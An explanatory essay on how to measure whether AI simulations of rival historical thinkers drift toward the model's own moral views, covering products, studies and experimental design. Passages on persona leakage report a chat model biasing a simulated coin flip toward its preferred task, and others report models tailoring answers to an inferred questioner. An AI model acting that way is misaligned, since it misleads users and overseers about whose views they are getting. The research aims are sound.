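# Measuring whether AI simulations of rival thinkers converge on the model's own moral views

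## Why simulated thinkers may all sound alike

A simulated thinker is a language model that answers questions as a named philosopher or other intellectual, usually because someone has typed an instruction such as "answer as Thomas Aquinas would". That instruction, along with any background text, is called a persona prompt. A student can use persona prompts to ask simulations of Aquinas, John Stuart Mill and Confucius about issues that none of them faced, such as embryo research or the privacy of phone records. The exercise is of little use unless the three simulations differ about as much as the three men would have. A model might instead give roughly its own answer under each name, and a reader who does not know the three thinkers well would have trouble noticing.

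Simulated thinkers converge when their views are more alike than the views of the people they simulate. Convergence can have several causes, and most of the difficulty in measuring it is in telling those causes apart.

### Two products

In January 2023 a software engineer, Sidhant Chaddha, released Historical Figures, an app that let users chat with simulations of famous people. It ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, according to a press report on the history site Bunk. In results collected by the news site Futurism, the simulated Andrew Jackson, a president who owned almost 100 slaves, replied "I treated everyone fairly, regardless of their race" when a user asked whether he was a racist. The simulated Jefferson Davis, who led the Confederacy, said that all individuals should be free. In the report on Bunk, a simulated Heinrich Himmler expressed regret for the Holocaust. All three expressed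 views on race close to those of a decent American in 2023.

The app's listing called it educational and suitable for anyone over nine. In Popular Science's *‘Historical’ AI chatbots aren’t just inaccurate—they are dangerous*, Ekaterina Babintseva, a historian of technology at Purdue University, objected that users can't see the underlying model's sources and so lose the ability to see how people construct historical knowledge. "There is no one narrative," she said. Without the sources, users also have no way to find out whether agreement between two figures in such an app comes from the historical record.

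Ask Jewish Lives, which Yale University Press launched in June 2026, is easier to check. According to Hadassah Magazine, it covers nine figures and draws its footnoted answers only from the biographies in the press's Jewish Lives series. Andrew Silow-Carroll, writing in J. Weekly, asked three of the figures whether they favoured a Jewish nation-state or a homeland shared with the Palestinians. The simulated Henrietta Szold, founder of the women's organisation Hadassah, wanted a single land where Jews and Arabs might live together. The simulated Albert Einstein said that being a nation had never required establishing a nation-state. The simulated Louis Brandeis, a Supreme Court justice, hoped for a secular democracy with a Jewish majority and equal rights for the Arab minority.

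The match between the simulated Szold and Einstein may reflect their real views rather than convergence. Readers can check it against the biographies cited in the footnotes, and the same system gave Brandeis a different position.

The question was also easy because the biographies cover what all three thought about it. Silow-Carroll then asked the simulated Akiva, a Talmudic sage, whether AI would tempt scholars to hand their thinking over to a machine, and the reply warned against confusing "the vessel with the spring". No biography can contain Akiva's view of AI, so part of the answer had to come from the model. The writer Emily Tamkin makes a similar objection to the product. She argues that nobody can ask the great minds of the past what they would think of the present, and that readers have to try to reason it out themselves. Most historical thinkers are to some degree in Akiva's position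 on present-day moral controversies.

### How a model simulates a person

A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text, given all the earlier tokens, written P(w<sub>n+1</sub> | w<sub>1</sub> … w<sub>n</sub>). Software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

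Developers first train the model to predict an enormous body of human writing. A model with only this training is called a base model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains that prediction leads to imitation because a model needs some internal representation of what Barack Obama is like to continue one of his speeches well. Given the opening of an interview with Mill, a base model will continue with the kind of sentence made probable by Mill's writings and by what others have written about him.

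*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) compares a chatbot's role-play to improvised theatre and illustrates the point with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, guesses for a while, and then asks it to reveal the answer. If the user regenerates the last reply, a different object may appear that also fits all the earlier answers, because the model never settled on one. By the same reasoning, a prompt to play Mill yields a range of possible Mills, and any single answer is one draw from that range.

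Most people use chat models, which developers make by training a base model further on dialogues, reinforcing helpful and accurate replies and discouraging harmful ones. Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic describe this second stage as refining one character, the Assistant, among the many that the model can simulate. When a user asks a chat model about assisted dying with no further instructions, the reply comes from the Assistant. A model's default lean is the position it takes on a question when it is given no character to play and no information about the user.

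A test by Marks and colleagues suggests that the Assistant can affect text the model writes in other voices. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in a human user's voice, saying that a coin flip would decide between a task the model tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid. The message broke off just before the result. In one example, where heads meant the preferred task, the model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, the chat model favoured the outcome the Assistant would like, while its base model typically stayed around 50%. One reading they offer is "persona leakage", in which the Assistant's traits affect everything the model generates. They also discuss the possibility that the model is like an unfaithful actor, such as one who has Hamlet argue for higher actors' pay. The test concerned tasks and an anonymous user, so it makes leakage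 into a simulated Kant plausible but doesn't show that it happens.

### Four explanations and an opposite failure

Simulations of Aquinas, Mill and Confucius may give similar answers because the thinkers themselves would have agreed. Rival moral theories often condemn the same act for different reasons. Bentham opposed cruelty to animals because animals suffer, and Kant opposed it because he thought it hardened people towards one another. A simulation in which both condemn bullfighting is therefore not obviously inaccurate.

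Alternatively, the model may be projecting its default lean, the position it takes when answering as itself. The pull toward the default is the part of a simulated thinker's error that points toward that position. This pull is easy to confuse with presentism, the habit of reading today's values into the past. *TimeCapsule* (2026), which introduces a model trained only on texts from 1800 to 1875, describes ordinary models as mimicking nineteenth-century diction while embedding modern political and ethical frameworks. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that prompting alone did not make models write convincingly as people from an earlier time. Presentism and the default lean overlap where nearly everyone today agrees. Hardly any modern text defends slavery, so a simulated Jefferson Davis who opposes it could reflect modern writing in general. Modern writers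 are divided on assisted dying, so the default lean would determine which side a simulated Aquinas takes, while presentism alone would not.

Projection cannot be the full explanation, though. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) tested seven chat models with 200,000 invented persona descriptions and found that the personas moved the models' political answers away from their defaults. Larger models shifted more widely and toward more polarised positions. A model may treat a famous philosopher differently from an invented person. Still, a persona prompt probably shifts the answer part of the way toward the thinker's view, and how far short it falls is an open question.

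A third possibility is compression, in which the simulated thinkers' answers shrink toward the middle of the scale, regardless of where the model's default views lie. A habit of hedging would be enough to cause this, because it would turn both a firm prohibition and a firm permission into "it depends".

Finally, the model may be adjusting its answers to please the user. Tailoring to the user means changing an answer to suit an identity or opinion the user has revealed. For example, a user who mentions being a vegetarian might get a simulated Aristotle who favors vegetarianism. The model may also adjust its answers for users who reveal nothing about themselves. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), models asked to guess which answer an unidentified questioner would prefer picked the one associated with Democrats 75% of the time. Part of what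 looks like a model's own lean could therefore be a guess about its audience.

Simulations can also err in the opposite direction, through caricature, which pushes rival thinkers further apart than they were or makes members of one school too alike. The best evidence of caricature in historical simulation comes from *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a test of 866 questions built on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930, most of them by little-known authors. The strongest models scored about 72 when they had to write a passage suited to a particular context, on a scale where authentic passages averaged 90. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 26, so models have improved quickly. Some of the remaining errors come from exaggerating whatever in the period departs from today's norms, with misplaced thees and thous and female characters who are too pious.

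Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) document the second form of caricature, sameness within a group, in *The Chameleon's Limit*. They gave a personality questionnaire to 1,144 simulated people, all running on one model. The simulated answers fell into separate clusters, while those of 2,058 real respondents were spread continuously. Shi and Haupt (2026) found something similar in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, where simulated philosophers agreed with fellow specialists far more than real philosophers do. A model could therefore exaggerate the differences between Kantians and utilitarians while leaving out the disagreements among Kantians.

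### Why one conversation cannot settle it

In a hypothetical example, a user asks two simulated thinkers, A and B, to answer a question on a scale from 1 (always wrong) to 7 (always permissible). A answers 4 and B answers 6. The invented figures below show five ways of arriving at that pair.

| Explanation | Where A and B really stood | What the model does | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real agreement | 4 and 6 | Reports both correctly | 4 and 6 |
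| Projection | 2 and 6 | Moves each halfway to its default lean, 6 | 4 and 6 |
| Compression | 4 and 7 | Moves each a third of the way to the midpoint, 4 | 4 and 6 |
| Tailoring to the user | 2 and 6 | Moves each halfway to the user's view, 6 | 4 and 6 |
| Caricature | 4.5 and 5.5 | Doubles the distance between them | 4 and 6 |

The user sees only the last column. Asking again would show how much the answers vary between draws, but it would not fill in the other columns.

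Chaddha told NBC News, as NDTV reported, that he removed from Historical Figures any response he detected as racist, sexist or hateful. Such a filter can make Jackson and Davis sound alike even if the underlying model gives them different views. He also suggested that people are wrong to expect such figures to be truthful, which is partly right. The real Jackson described Indian removal to Congress as a benevolent policy, so a faithful simulation might well defend it in flattering terms. But this doesn't explain a simulated Davis who rejects slavery, which the real Davis defended.

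An experiment can separate the explanations by filling in the missing columns and varying one thing at a time. The second column needs experts' judgements, on a fixed scale, of the position each thinker held or would hold. If the experts' ratings are 4 and 6, the agreement is real. Recording the model's default lean separately helps to distinguish projection from compression, provided that the lean is well away from the midpoint. The most useful thinker for this test is one whose position lies between the lean and the midpoint. If experts place him at 5, projection toward a lean of 6 raises the answer, while compression toward a midpoint of 4 lowers it. To test for tailoring, the experimenter tells the model that the user's position is 2 instead of 6 and checks whether the answers move toward 2. Comparing a base model's answers with those of the chat model made from it gives some indication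 of whether the pull came from assistant training.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to combine rival historical thinkers, expert labels, base and chat models, and users with different identities. Existing studies cover these elements separately. Shi and Haupt compared seven models with the recorded views of 277 professional philosophers, but these philosophers are living people who could answer for themselves. Underwood and colleagues studied the past, but they tried to avoid well-known authors and scored answers against passages from the period rather than experts' judgements of where rival thinkers stood.

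### What is at stake

Schools are already a market for these products. Jewish Lives offers lesson plans for high schools and universities, and GBH (2026) reported that Virtual WayBack, a Massachusetts company that makes digital replicas of historical figures, had become an official programming partner for the 250th anniversary of the United States. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic disciplines, suggests having the models emulate Plato, Nietzsche or Confucius on modern issues, and staging debates between Kantians and utilitarians to teach ethics. If the simulations converge, students will conclude that the choice between the two theories makes little practical difference, whereas if the simulations are caricatures, students would conclude that no sensible person could hold either theory. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), in which people talked to a model limited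 to text from before 1931, warns that even such a model should not be treated as a person sampled from a historical population.

*OMIT the Action* (2026), a study of whether models favour inaction, uses five simulated perspectives, drawn from Bentham, Kant, Aristotle, the care ethicist Nel Noddings and the contractualist T. M. Scanlon. It uses disagreement among them as a sign that a choice is hard, and does not treat their verdicts as the correct moral answers. Convergence would reduce that disagreement and make some hard choices look easy. Someone who consults such a panel before a real decision runs a related risk, because five matching answers look like independent support for a course of action when they may all reflect the model's default leaning.

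## Choosing the thinkers, the questions and the version of each thinker

An experiment on convergence has to start with thinkers who disagreed, because otherwise there is no gap for the model to shrink. The simplest way to find them is to draw from two traditions that have long been at odds. Natural law theory, which derives moral rules from the purposes it finds in human nature, pairs well with utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effects on well-being. Aquinas counted homosexual acts as gravely sinful, while Bentham wrote at length against punishing them. Confucians and liberals differ over how far duties to parents and rulers limit what people may decide for themselves. Another option is to pair followers of Edmund Burke, who defended inherited institutions, with Marxists. Burke praised the inheritance of property as a main support of society, and the *Communist Manifesto* called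 for its abolition.

Some pairs make it easier than others to tell projection from compression. On many questions, a chat model's default lean is probably close to the liberal or utilitarian side, so in pairs with such a side, projection would mostly distort the other one. Between Burke and Marx, the lean may fall somewhere in the middle, where projection and compression would produce much the same answers. A Burkean–Marxist pair is still worth including, but it should be used with questions on which the model leans clearly one way.

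Each side also needs several members. Bentham wanted to abolish the death penalty, but Mill defended it for aggravated murder in an 1868 speech to Parliament. If Mill were a study's only utilitarian, utilitarianism would appear to agree with Aquinas, who also defended executions. In *AI As A Time Machine*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein had Claude review *Nudge*, his book with Richard Thaler about steering people's choices without restricting them, first as Friedrich Hayek and then as Mill. The simulated Hayek accepted nudges by competing private firms but not by the state. The simulated Mill recommended the book, provided that nudges stay visible and easy to refuse. Both men belong to the liberal tradition, and either one alone would have given a misleading idea of it. Both simulations also accepted the book's premise that people choose badly. Sunstein did not score the reviews against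 anything, so they can't show whether the real men would have agreed.

With several members per side, an experimenter can also check whether the model makes a school too uniform. Dellaferrera (2025) took this furthest, in a study of whether science describes reality as it is. The study had a model impersonate each of more than 500 physicists and philosophers of science who had taken a survey, then compared the model's answers with theirs statistically. Nobody can survey dead philosophers, so specialists would have to rate each one on every question, and three to five a side is more realistic.

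The thinkers on the two sides should be roughly matched in date and fame. If all the natural law theorists are medieval and all the utilitarians Victorian, presentism will distort the first group more, and the result will look like a bias against natural law. Adding Jacques Maritain, a Thomist who died in 1973, would help. Fame matters because a model's training data contains far more about Mill than about Henry Sidgwick, a later utilitarian.

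### Choosing the questions

Each question should divide the two traditions, and the model's default lean should favor each tradition on some of the questions. The invented figures below show why, on a scale from 1 (always wrong) to 7 (always permissible). In one explanation, the model moves each thinker's answer halfway to its default lean. In the other, the default lean has no effect, but the model reproduces utilitarianism more accurately than natural law and moves the natural law theorist's answer halfway to the utilitarian's.

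| Question | Experts' ratings (natural lawyer, utilitarian) | Default lean | Answers if the model pulls toward its lean | Answers if the model makes natural lawyers more utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research that destroys embryos | 1 and 6 | 6 | 3.5 and 6 | 3.5 and 6 |
| Killing one patient to save five with the organs | 1 and 5 | 1 | 1 and 3 | 3 and 5 |

Repeating the embryo question cannot distinguish between the two explanations, but asking the organ question can, because there the model leans toward the natural lawyer's position. A list containing only questions like the embryo one would show that the thinkers converge, but not what they converge on. The experimenter has to measure the model's lean before settling the list, since guesses about its views may be wrong and the views may change with the next release.

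Some of the questions should be ones the thinker answered in writing. These check the model's recall, and they are most useful when the written answer goes against present-day opinion. Mill on the death penalty and Marx on child labour are two examples. In 1875 Marx wrote that a general ban on child labour was incompatible with large-scale industry and would be reactionary. If a simulated Marx demands a ban, the model is wrong about something Marx wrote, and its answers about gig work deserve little trust. If it gets child labour right but drifts toward the model's default lean on gig work, the more likely explanation is that the model knows Marx but falls back on its own views where his writings don't cover the question.

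Passing the check proves less when the passage is famous. Kant's refusal to allow a lie even to a murderer at the door appears in many textbooks, so a model can repeat it without being able to apply his ethics to other cases. Letters and minor works make a harder test, as does describing the case in new words.

Many questions fall between these two kinds. John Haldane and Patrick Lee report in *Aquinas on Human Ensoulment, Abortion and the Value of Life* (2003) that Aquinas left more than eight and a half million words but mentioned ending a pregnancy in only three places, each time briefly and while discussing something else. He clearly had views that bear on abortion, but readers have to piece them together from his accounts of homicide, the soul and human reproduction. A study should record which kind each question is, because averaging results across the kinds would hide the contrast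 that makes the recall check useful.

### Three versions of Aquinas

"What would Aquinas say about embryo research?" could refer to any of three versions of Aquinas. The period version knows only what Aquinas knew. The informed version keeps his principles and learns the relevant modern facts. The reflective version has also considered the arguments that philosophers have made since his death. The right answer can differ among these versions, so an experimenter who has not chosen one may mark a correct answer wrong.

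Take the question of whether destroying a five-day-old embryo, about the age at which laboratories extract stem cells, kills a human being.

The period Aquinas would answer no. He followed Aristotle in thinking that semen shapes menstrual blood through a "formative power" that comes from the father. On his account, the embryo first has only the kind of soul that plants have, then the kind that animals have. God gives it a rational soul, which makes it a human being, once its body has suitable organs. In one passage Aquinas put this at 40 days for males and 90 for females. He still considered ending a pregnancy before then a grave sin, but Haldane and Lee explain that the sin was in effect contraception, not homicide.

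Haldane and Lee argue that the informed Aquinas, who knows modern embryology, would say that an embryo has a human soul from fertilisation. Aquinas held that a body must be suited to its soul, and that a process as orderly as an embryo's growth needs an adequate cause. He placed that cause in the semen because he thought the mother's material could not organise itself. Modern embryologists have found no separate agent left over from the semen after fertilisation. The embryo directs its own growth, which Haldane and Lee say requires a human soul on Aquinas's principles.

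Robert Pasnau gives the informed Aquinas the same embryology and reaches the opposite answer. In *Souls and the Beginning of Life (A Reply to Haldane and Lee)* (2003), he uses Aquinas's metaphysics to argue that abortion is always a grave loss but is murder only after roughly the middle of the second trimester. On his reading, a rational soul requires a brain developed enough to support thought. Haldane and Lee object that a newborn's brain isn't developed enough either, so a six-week-old infant would not count as human. They continued the dispute in *Rational Souls and the Beginning of Life (A Reply to Robert Pasnau)* (2003).

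Much of the disagreement is about what Aquinas meant by a potentiality. In *Aquinas's Account of Human Embryogenesis and Recent Interpretations*, Eberl (2005) uses his own Spanish to illustrate two kinds of capacity. He can speak the language now, even when he is silent, whereas before he studied it he had only the natural ability to learn it. Pasnau requires something like the first kind of capacity for thought, but Eberl thinks that Aquinas's principles need only the second, which an embryo has once fertilisation is complete. According to a review in the Catholic magazine America, Fabrizio Amerini argues that no scientific knowledge about conception bears on whether Aquinas's view was sound.

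The reflective Aquinas would also have to consider an argument between Norman Ford and Germain Grisez, which Eberl discusses in *A Thomistic Perspective on the Beginning of Personhood* (2007). Ford holds that the cells of a very early embryo are distinct organisms whose internal clocks run in step. Grisez replies that cells running in step are what one would expect in a single organism. If Ford is right, a five-day-old embryo is not yet one body that one soul could inform, and an Aquinas persuaded by him would go back to answering no. He might still forbid the research for the reason Pope John Paul II gave in 1995: the mere probability that a human person is present is enough to rule out killing an embryo.

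So the answer may change from no to yes and back to no while Aquinas's basic principles stay the same. If the question were whether the research is permissible, all three versions would probably say no. The legal scholar's habit of looking for a balance of interests can produce another version of Aquinas. In *Equity and Principles*, the philosopher Stephen Toulmin (1982) cites the passage with the 40 and 90 days as evidence that Aquinas stood close to *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 ruling that established a right to abortion in the United States. Haldane and Lee cite the same passage but insist that Aquinas thought early abortion gravely wrong. The two accounts conflict much less if Toulmin is describing how the seriousness of abortion changes during pregnancy, not whether it is ever allowed.

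Researchers have to ask the experts and the model about the same version of each thinker. If specialists rate the period Aquinas at 1 on the claim that the research kills a human being, and the model answers 7 as the informed Aquinas, the scorer will record the largest error the scale permits, though Haldane and Lee would say the model had made no error. The next section covers how specialists arrive at such ratings and what to do when they disagree, as they have here.

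The three versions also need different prompts. For the period version, the experimenter tells the model to ignore everything after the thinker's death, or uses a model trained only on old texts. For the informed version, the experimenter gives the model a short sheet of facts. Toulmin described something close to the informed version in a 2004 interview for HHS, the US health department. He believed that Franklin, Jefferson and Washington would have understood how the Constitution applies to radio or rockets if someone had explained the inventions to them.

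The sheet is hard to write because a sentence can look like biology and still settle the moral question. Haldane and Lee quote a 1987 Vatican document which says that recent science recognises the identity of "a new human individual" in the fertilised egg. Ford would dispute that. It would be safer to write that egg and sperm each supply half the chromosomes, that no separate part of the sperm goes on to direct development, and that the embryo can still split into twins.

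Projection is hardest to detect in the reflective version, which also gives the model the main modern arguments on each side. If a simulated Aquinas adopts the model's default leaning after reading those arguments, he may have been persuaded, as the real Aquinas might have been, or the model may have used the arguments to return to its own opinion. The informed version is therefore better for the main test on new questions, and the period version is better for questions the thinker answered in writing. Results for the reflective version are worth reporting separately.

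### When rivals really agree

The most ambitious argument that rival moral theories agree comes from Derek Parfit's *On What Matters* (2011), which considers three theories. Kantians ask which principles everyone could will as universal laws. Contractualists, following T. M. Scanlon, ask which principles nobody could reasonably reject. Rule consequentialists ask which rules would have the best results if people accepted them. Parfit wrote that supporters of the three theories "are climbing the mountain on different sides" (quoted in *On What Matters, Volumes 1 and 2*, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews), although many philosophers take the theories to be deeply opposed.

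Parfit began by revising Kant's test so that principles pass if everyone could rationally will that everyone accept them. He held that each person has strong impartial reasons to choose the principles that would make things go best, and that nobody has decisive reasons to choose differently. He also held that no other principles pass the test. If he is right, the Kantian must accept the same principles as the rule consequentialist. Parfit then argued that these are also the principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and called the combined view the Triple Theory.

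Michael Ridge, in *Climb every mountain?*, argues that Parfit's argument is unsound, partly because of how it treats rule consequentialism. The results of a rule depend on how many people accept it, and a rule that works well when everyone accepts it may work badly when a tenth of the population doesn't. Ridge thinks Parfit accounts for these different levels of acceptance in the wrong way, and proposes a different form of rule utilitarianism to avoid the problem. McNaughton and Rawling, in *Parfit's 'Triple Theory' and its Troubles*, report Parfit as claiming that the three theories are compatible when "suitably interpreted". For simulated thinkers, the interpretation matters most. Parfit revised Kant's formula before arguing that it agreed with the other two theories. Bentham judged particular acts as well as rules by their consequences, and the Triple Theory leaves out that kind of consequentialism.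 It also doesn't cover Aquinas, Confucius, Burke or Marx.

Parfit's claim therefore gives little reason to expect the period versions of Kant and Bentham to agree. It gives more reason to expect agreement between the reflective versions, because they have had the chance to revise their theories as he proposed.

Toulmin's evidence for agreement comes from his work in the mid-1970s for the US National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, which advised on the ethics of medical and psychological experiments on people. Its eleven members were five scientists and six non-scientists, including lawyers and theologians, and observers expected them to quarrel endlessly. In almost every case the members came close to agreement, even on such details as consent for research on five-year-olds, as long as they took one type of difficult case at a time and compared it with clearer ones. But they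 justified their shared conclusions differently, with the Catholics appealing to Catholic principles and the humanists to humanist ones.

Toulmin and Albert Jonsen, who had served on the commission, drew on this experience in a book defending casuistry, or reasoning from one case to another. A chapter from the National Academies treats the commission as an instance of overlapping consensus, in which people reach the same conclusion from different premises. Sunstein's lecture *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* describes the same pattern in law, which he calls incompletely theorised agreement. It opens with a passage from Mill, who thought that people agree more easily on intermediate principles than on first principles. If a simulated Mill agreed with a simulated Aquinas about a particular case, that would at least be consistent with what the real Mill expected.

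There are several reasons for caution about the commission. Its members were Americans of one decade who met, heard the same evidence and had to produce recommendations together, none of which is true of Aquinas and Mill. Toulmin said in the 2004 interview that the members had been too easily satisfied with stating their basic principles and had not thought enough about balancing them against one another. Some of their agreement may have come from avoiding the hardest conflicts. A Commonweal review of *The Abuse of Casuistry*, Jonsen and Toulmin's book, questions whether casuistry is the right name for a procedure in which the principles emerged only after the solutions, and calls the book's history unreliable.

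Toulmin himself raised the obvious counterexample, abortion. He blamed the public deadlock on people who insisted on arguing from absolute principles, such as a right to life or a right to choose. But people may turn to principles because they already disagree about abortion, and comparing it with clearer cases won't help if they disagree about which cases it resembles. A broad label like "medical ethics" therefore doesn't show whether two traditions will differ, so the experimenter has to check each question.

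A design that treats every agreement as an error would penalise a model for simulating the commissioners accurately. To avoid this, the experimenter compares the distance between two simulated thinkers with the distance between experts' ratings of the same two people, rather than assuming they disagree. The list should also include some questions on which the experts rate the rivals' views as similar, such as cruelty to animals for Kant and Bentham. These questions reveal caricature too. If the simulated Kant permits bullfighting and the experts say he would have condemned it, the model may be exaggerating his difference from Bentham.

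A study should record each simulated thinker's verdict separately from the reasons given for it. If the simulated Bentham and the simulated Kant both condemn bullfighting for the bull's sake, their verdicts are accurate, and the model's projection of its own view shows only in Kant's reasoning. Specialists could read the reasons with the names removed and try to identify the school each came from.

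Each thinker should answer in a separate conversation. The commissioners reached their agreement by talking, and simulated thinkers who read one another's replies may also move closer together for reasons unrelated to the default lean.

### Two early attempts

For his master's thesis at TU Wien, *Artificially Intelligent Political Agents*, Buchner (2024) ran an experiment in which the thinkers did read one another's replies. He used GPT-4 to simulate Churchill, Marx and Machiavelli in a panel discussion, with another copy of the model as moderator. He prompted the model to play each thinker and used a retrieval system to supply it with passages from written sources. Buchner chose the three because their ideologies were opposed and each left plenty of text.

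His first measure was a personality test of 120 questions covering the "Big Five" traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness. GPT-4 took the test as itself and then as each of the three men. The simulated Machiavelli scored much lower on agreeableness than the other two, and all three scored higher on neuroticism and lower on agreeableness and conscientiousness than GPT-4 did as itself. The prompts evidently changed the answers, but Buchner points out that the test cannot show whether the simulations were accurate, because no test results exist for the real men.

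For his second measure, five readers with some knowledge of history and the three figures completed a fifteen-question survey and gave interviews. Each read three discussions: one on a topic the reader chose, one on climate change and one on economic recession. Four of the five said the first discussion captured the men's style very accurately, and the fifth did not know. The readers thought the recession discussion was the best. All five picked out its moral and ethical viewpoints as convincing, compared with three for the discussions on their own topics and two for climate change. Several suggested this was because all three men had lived through economic crises.

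That fits the expectation that simulations do better when the thinker left material to work from, but it is weak evidence because there were only five readers and one discussion per topic. The readers were also judging whether the speakers sounded right. One said that a passage in which Machiavelli proposes a state-sponsored venture fund matched the reader's own view of Machiavelli well. Another found Marx's arguments so close to those of today's Austrian left that a real party could have made them. Buchner reports the comparison as praise, but it could equally be a sign of presentism.

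In Buchner's thesis, the three speakers mostly agreed on what the problems were and differed over how to solve them. GPT-4 may have given all three its own diagnosis and then added the remedies associated with each name, or the moderator's questions may have supplied the diagnosis. Buchner did not record GPT-4's own political answers or ask specialists to rate the real men's positions, so his results don't show which explanation is right. He also left out migration and military conflict because he considered them ethically difficult, which removed some of the questions most likely to divide the three.

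Kelly Truelove's LucretiusGPT is a model set up to answer from the works of Lucretius, the Roman poet who put the philosophy of Epicurus into verse. Daily Nous' *Philosophical Uses for LLMs* describes an early trial in which it wrote an extension to Lucretius's poem *De Rerum Natura*. Truelove noticed that the extension had a clear conclusion and an epilogue, whereas the original ends abruptly. Chat models tend to write tidy endings, and this one seems to have done so even when writing as Lucretius.

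He then gave it four thought experiments from a 2020 survey of professional philosophers and asked which position Epicurus would have favoured on each. Daily Nous' *AI As History of Philosophy Tool* reprints LucretiusGPT's answer on the experience machine, Robert Nozick's imaginary device that can simulate any experience. The answer was that Epicurus would probably refuse to enter, because he valued the truth about nature and the machine offers only an illusion of pleasure, his highest good.

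Most of the philosophers in the survey would refuse too, so the answer matches the one a model would probably give when speaking for itself. It also fits Epicurus rather poorly. He held that people would have no need to study nature if fears about the heavens and death did not trouble them. On this view, truth is valuable for the calm it brings, so he might have been tempted by a machine that guaranteed calm. Specialists could defend either answer, and without their ratings or a record of the model's default lean, the reply is only a suspected case of projection.

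Philosophers who commented on the post raised a broader objection. P.D. argued that extending a dead thinker's view to something he never considered is original philosophy and shouldn't be handed over to an algorithm. Kenny Easwaran replied that readers can judge an argument on its merits wherever it comes from. The two points are compatible. A good new argument in Epicurus's name may be worth reading, but only a comparison with what specialists think he would have said can show that it reflects his view.

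Another commenter, Rob Hughes, had asked ChatGPT how a man with a boat and a goat could cross a river. It answered as if this were the classic puzzle with several passengers and sent the man back and forth, when he only had to row across with the goat. Newer models are much less prone to such mistakes, but simulated thinkers could go wrong in a similar way on the trolley problem and the experience machine. Both have a large literature and a standard answer, which a model may repeat whichever thinker the prompt names. Changing the details of a famous case, or using an obscure one instead, makes this easier to detect.

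## Establishing what each thinker would have said

A living thinker can answer the questions directly, and a dead one may have left answers in writing. For the remaining questions, specialists have to judge what position the thinker would have taken and record it on a fixed scale as an expert label.

Political scientists find out where parties stand by surveying their politicians, analysing their manifestos, or asking experts to place them on a scale. Ecker et al. (2021), in *How and why party position estimates from manifestos*, compared the three methods and found that, on the general left–right scale, politicians and experts agreed with each other better than either did with the manifestos. Estimates from manifestos put parties too near the centre, and using other party documents instead did not fix this. A similar problem is likely when researchers work out a philosopher's position by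 coding his texts. Labels with that bias would put Aquinas and Bentham too close together, so a model that made their views too similar would look accurate.

### The Dennett experiment

The best-known comparison with a thinker's own answers involved the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who wrote about consciousness, free will and artificial intelligence. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) trained GPT-3 further (fine-tuned it) on Dennett's works. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions, which he answered before seeing any of the model's output, and then asked the model the same questions. They kept four of the model's answers to each question, without picking the best ones, and asked 425 people to identify Dennett's answer among the five.

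According to Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*, an earlier version of the experiment used Kant. Part of Dennett's appeal was that he was alive and could say what he thought of the results.

| Who judged | People | Questions each | Average correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett's work | 25 | 10 | 5.1 (51%) |
| Readers of Schwitzgebel's blog | 302 | 10 | 4.8 (48%) |
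| Paid online participants | 98 | 5 | 1.2 (24%) |

Guessing would get 20% of the answers right. The researchers had expected the experts to reach at least 80%, but none got all ten questions right and only one got nine. On two questions, about robots and free will, the experts picked one of the machine answers more often than Dennett's. Some of the clues had little to do with philosophy, such as the first names "Dave" and "Jerry" for fellow philosophers.

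The 51% measures how often the experts picked out the answer Dennett wrote, not how often the model gave his view. An expert could choose a machine answer that said the same thing as Dennett's, or let a clumsy sentence rule out a machine answer that gave his view correctly.

Someone who mistakes a model's answer for a thinker's own may also get the thinker's position wrong. Vice printed two of the answers to the question of whether people could ever build a robot with beliefs and desires, one by Dennett and one by GPT-3. One answer is that some existing robots already have them, and it cites the work of Rodney Brooks's group at MIT. The other is that today's smart machines don't have beliefs, because they can't act on them, and it recommends having a baby instead. Experts were worse at picking out Dennett's answer to this question than to any other. A reader who mistook GPT-3's answer for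 Dennett's would have attributed to him the opposite of what he said.

Dennett told Vice that most of the machine answers were "pretty good" and that he would sign on to a few of the best, but that a few others were nonsense or obviously got his views wrong. For measuring convergence, his verdict is more useful than the experts' score, but it is a general impression rather than a rating of each answer. *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* warns that convincing answers did not reliably match Dennett's views. The experiment simulated only one thinker, so it could not have detected convergence between two rivals.

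### Later imitations

GPT-3 dates from 2020, and the closest tests with newer models have used novelists and private individuals instead of philosophers. These tests mostly confirm that imitating someone's manner and getting their opinions right are separate skills.

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had chat models and professionally trained writers imitate 50 prize-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. When the models were given only a prompt, readers with graduate degrees in creative writing preferred the human imitations for style by about six to one. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works, such readers preferred its versions about 74% of the time. A persona prompt alone may therefore understate how well a model can imitate a prolific philosopher's prose. The readers did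 not judge whether the passages expressed what the authors believed.

In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built simulations of one volunteer from ten years of private messages, then asked people to rank the simulated replies alongside the volunteer's real ones. Five strangers ranked some simulations above the real person, while seven friends most often put the real replies first. Fine-tuning helped most with everyday chat, where style matters. Letting the model look up old messages helped more with questions about opinions and preferences.

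When asked about big and small cities, the volunteer preferred big ones. The version with fine-tuning alone said that both had their appeal. The volunteer's friends ranked this evasive reply above two others that leaned towards big cities, as the volunteer did, but in a less familiar style. This is only one question, but it shows that an evasive answer can rank well when people judge how closely it resembles someone.

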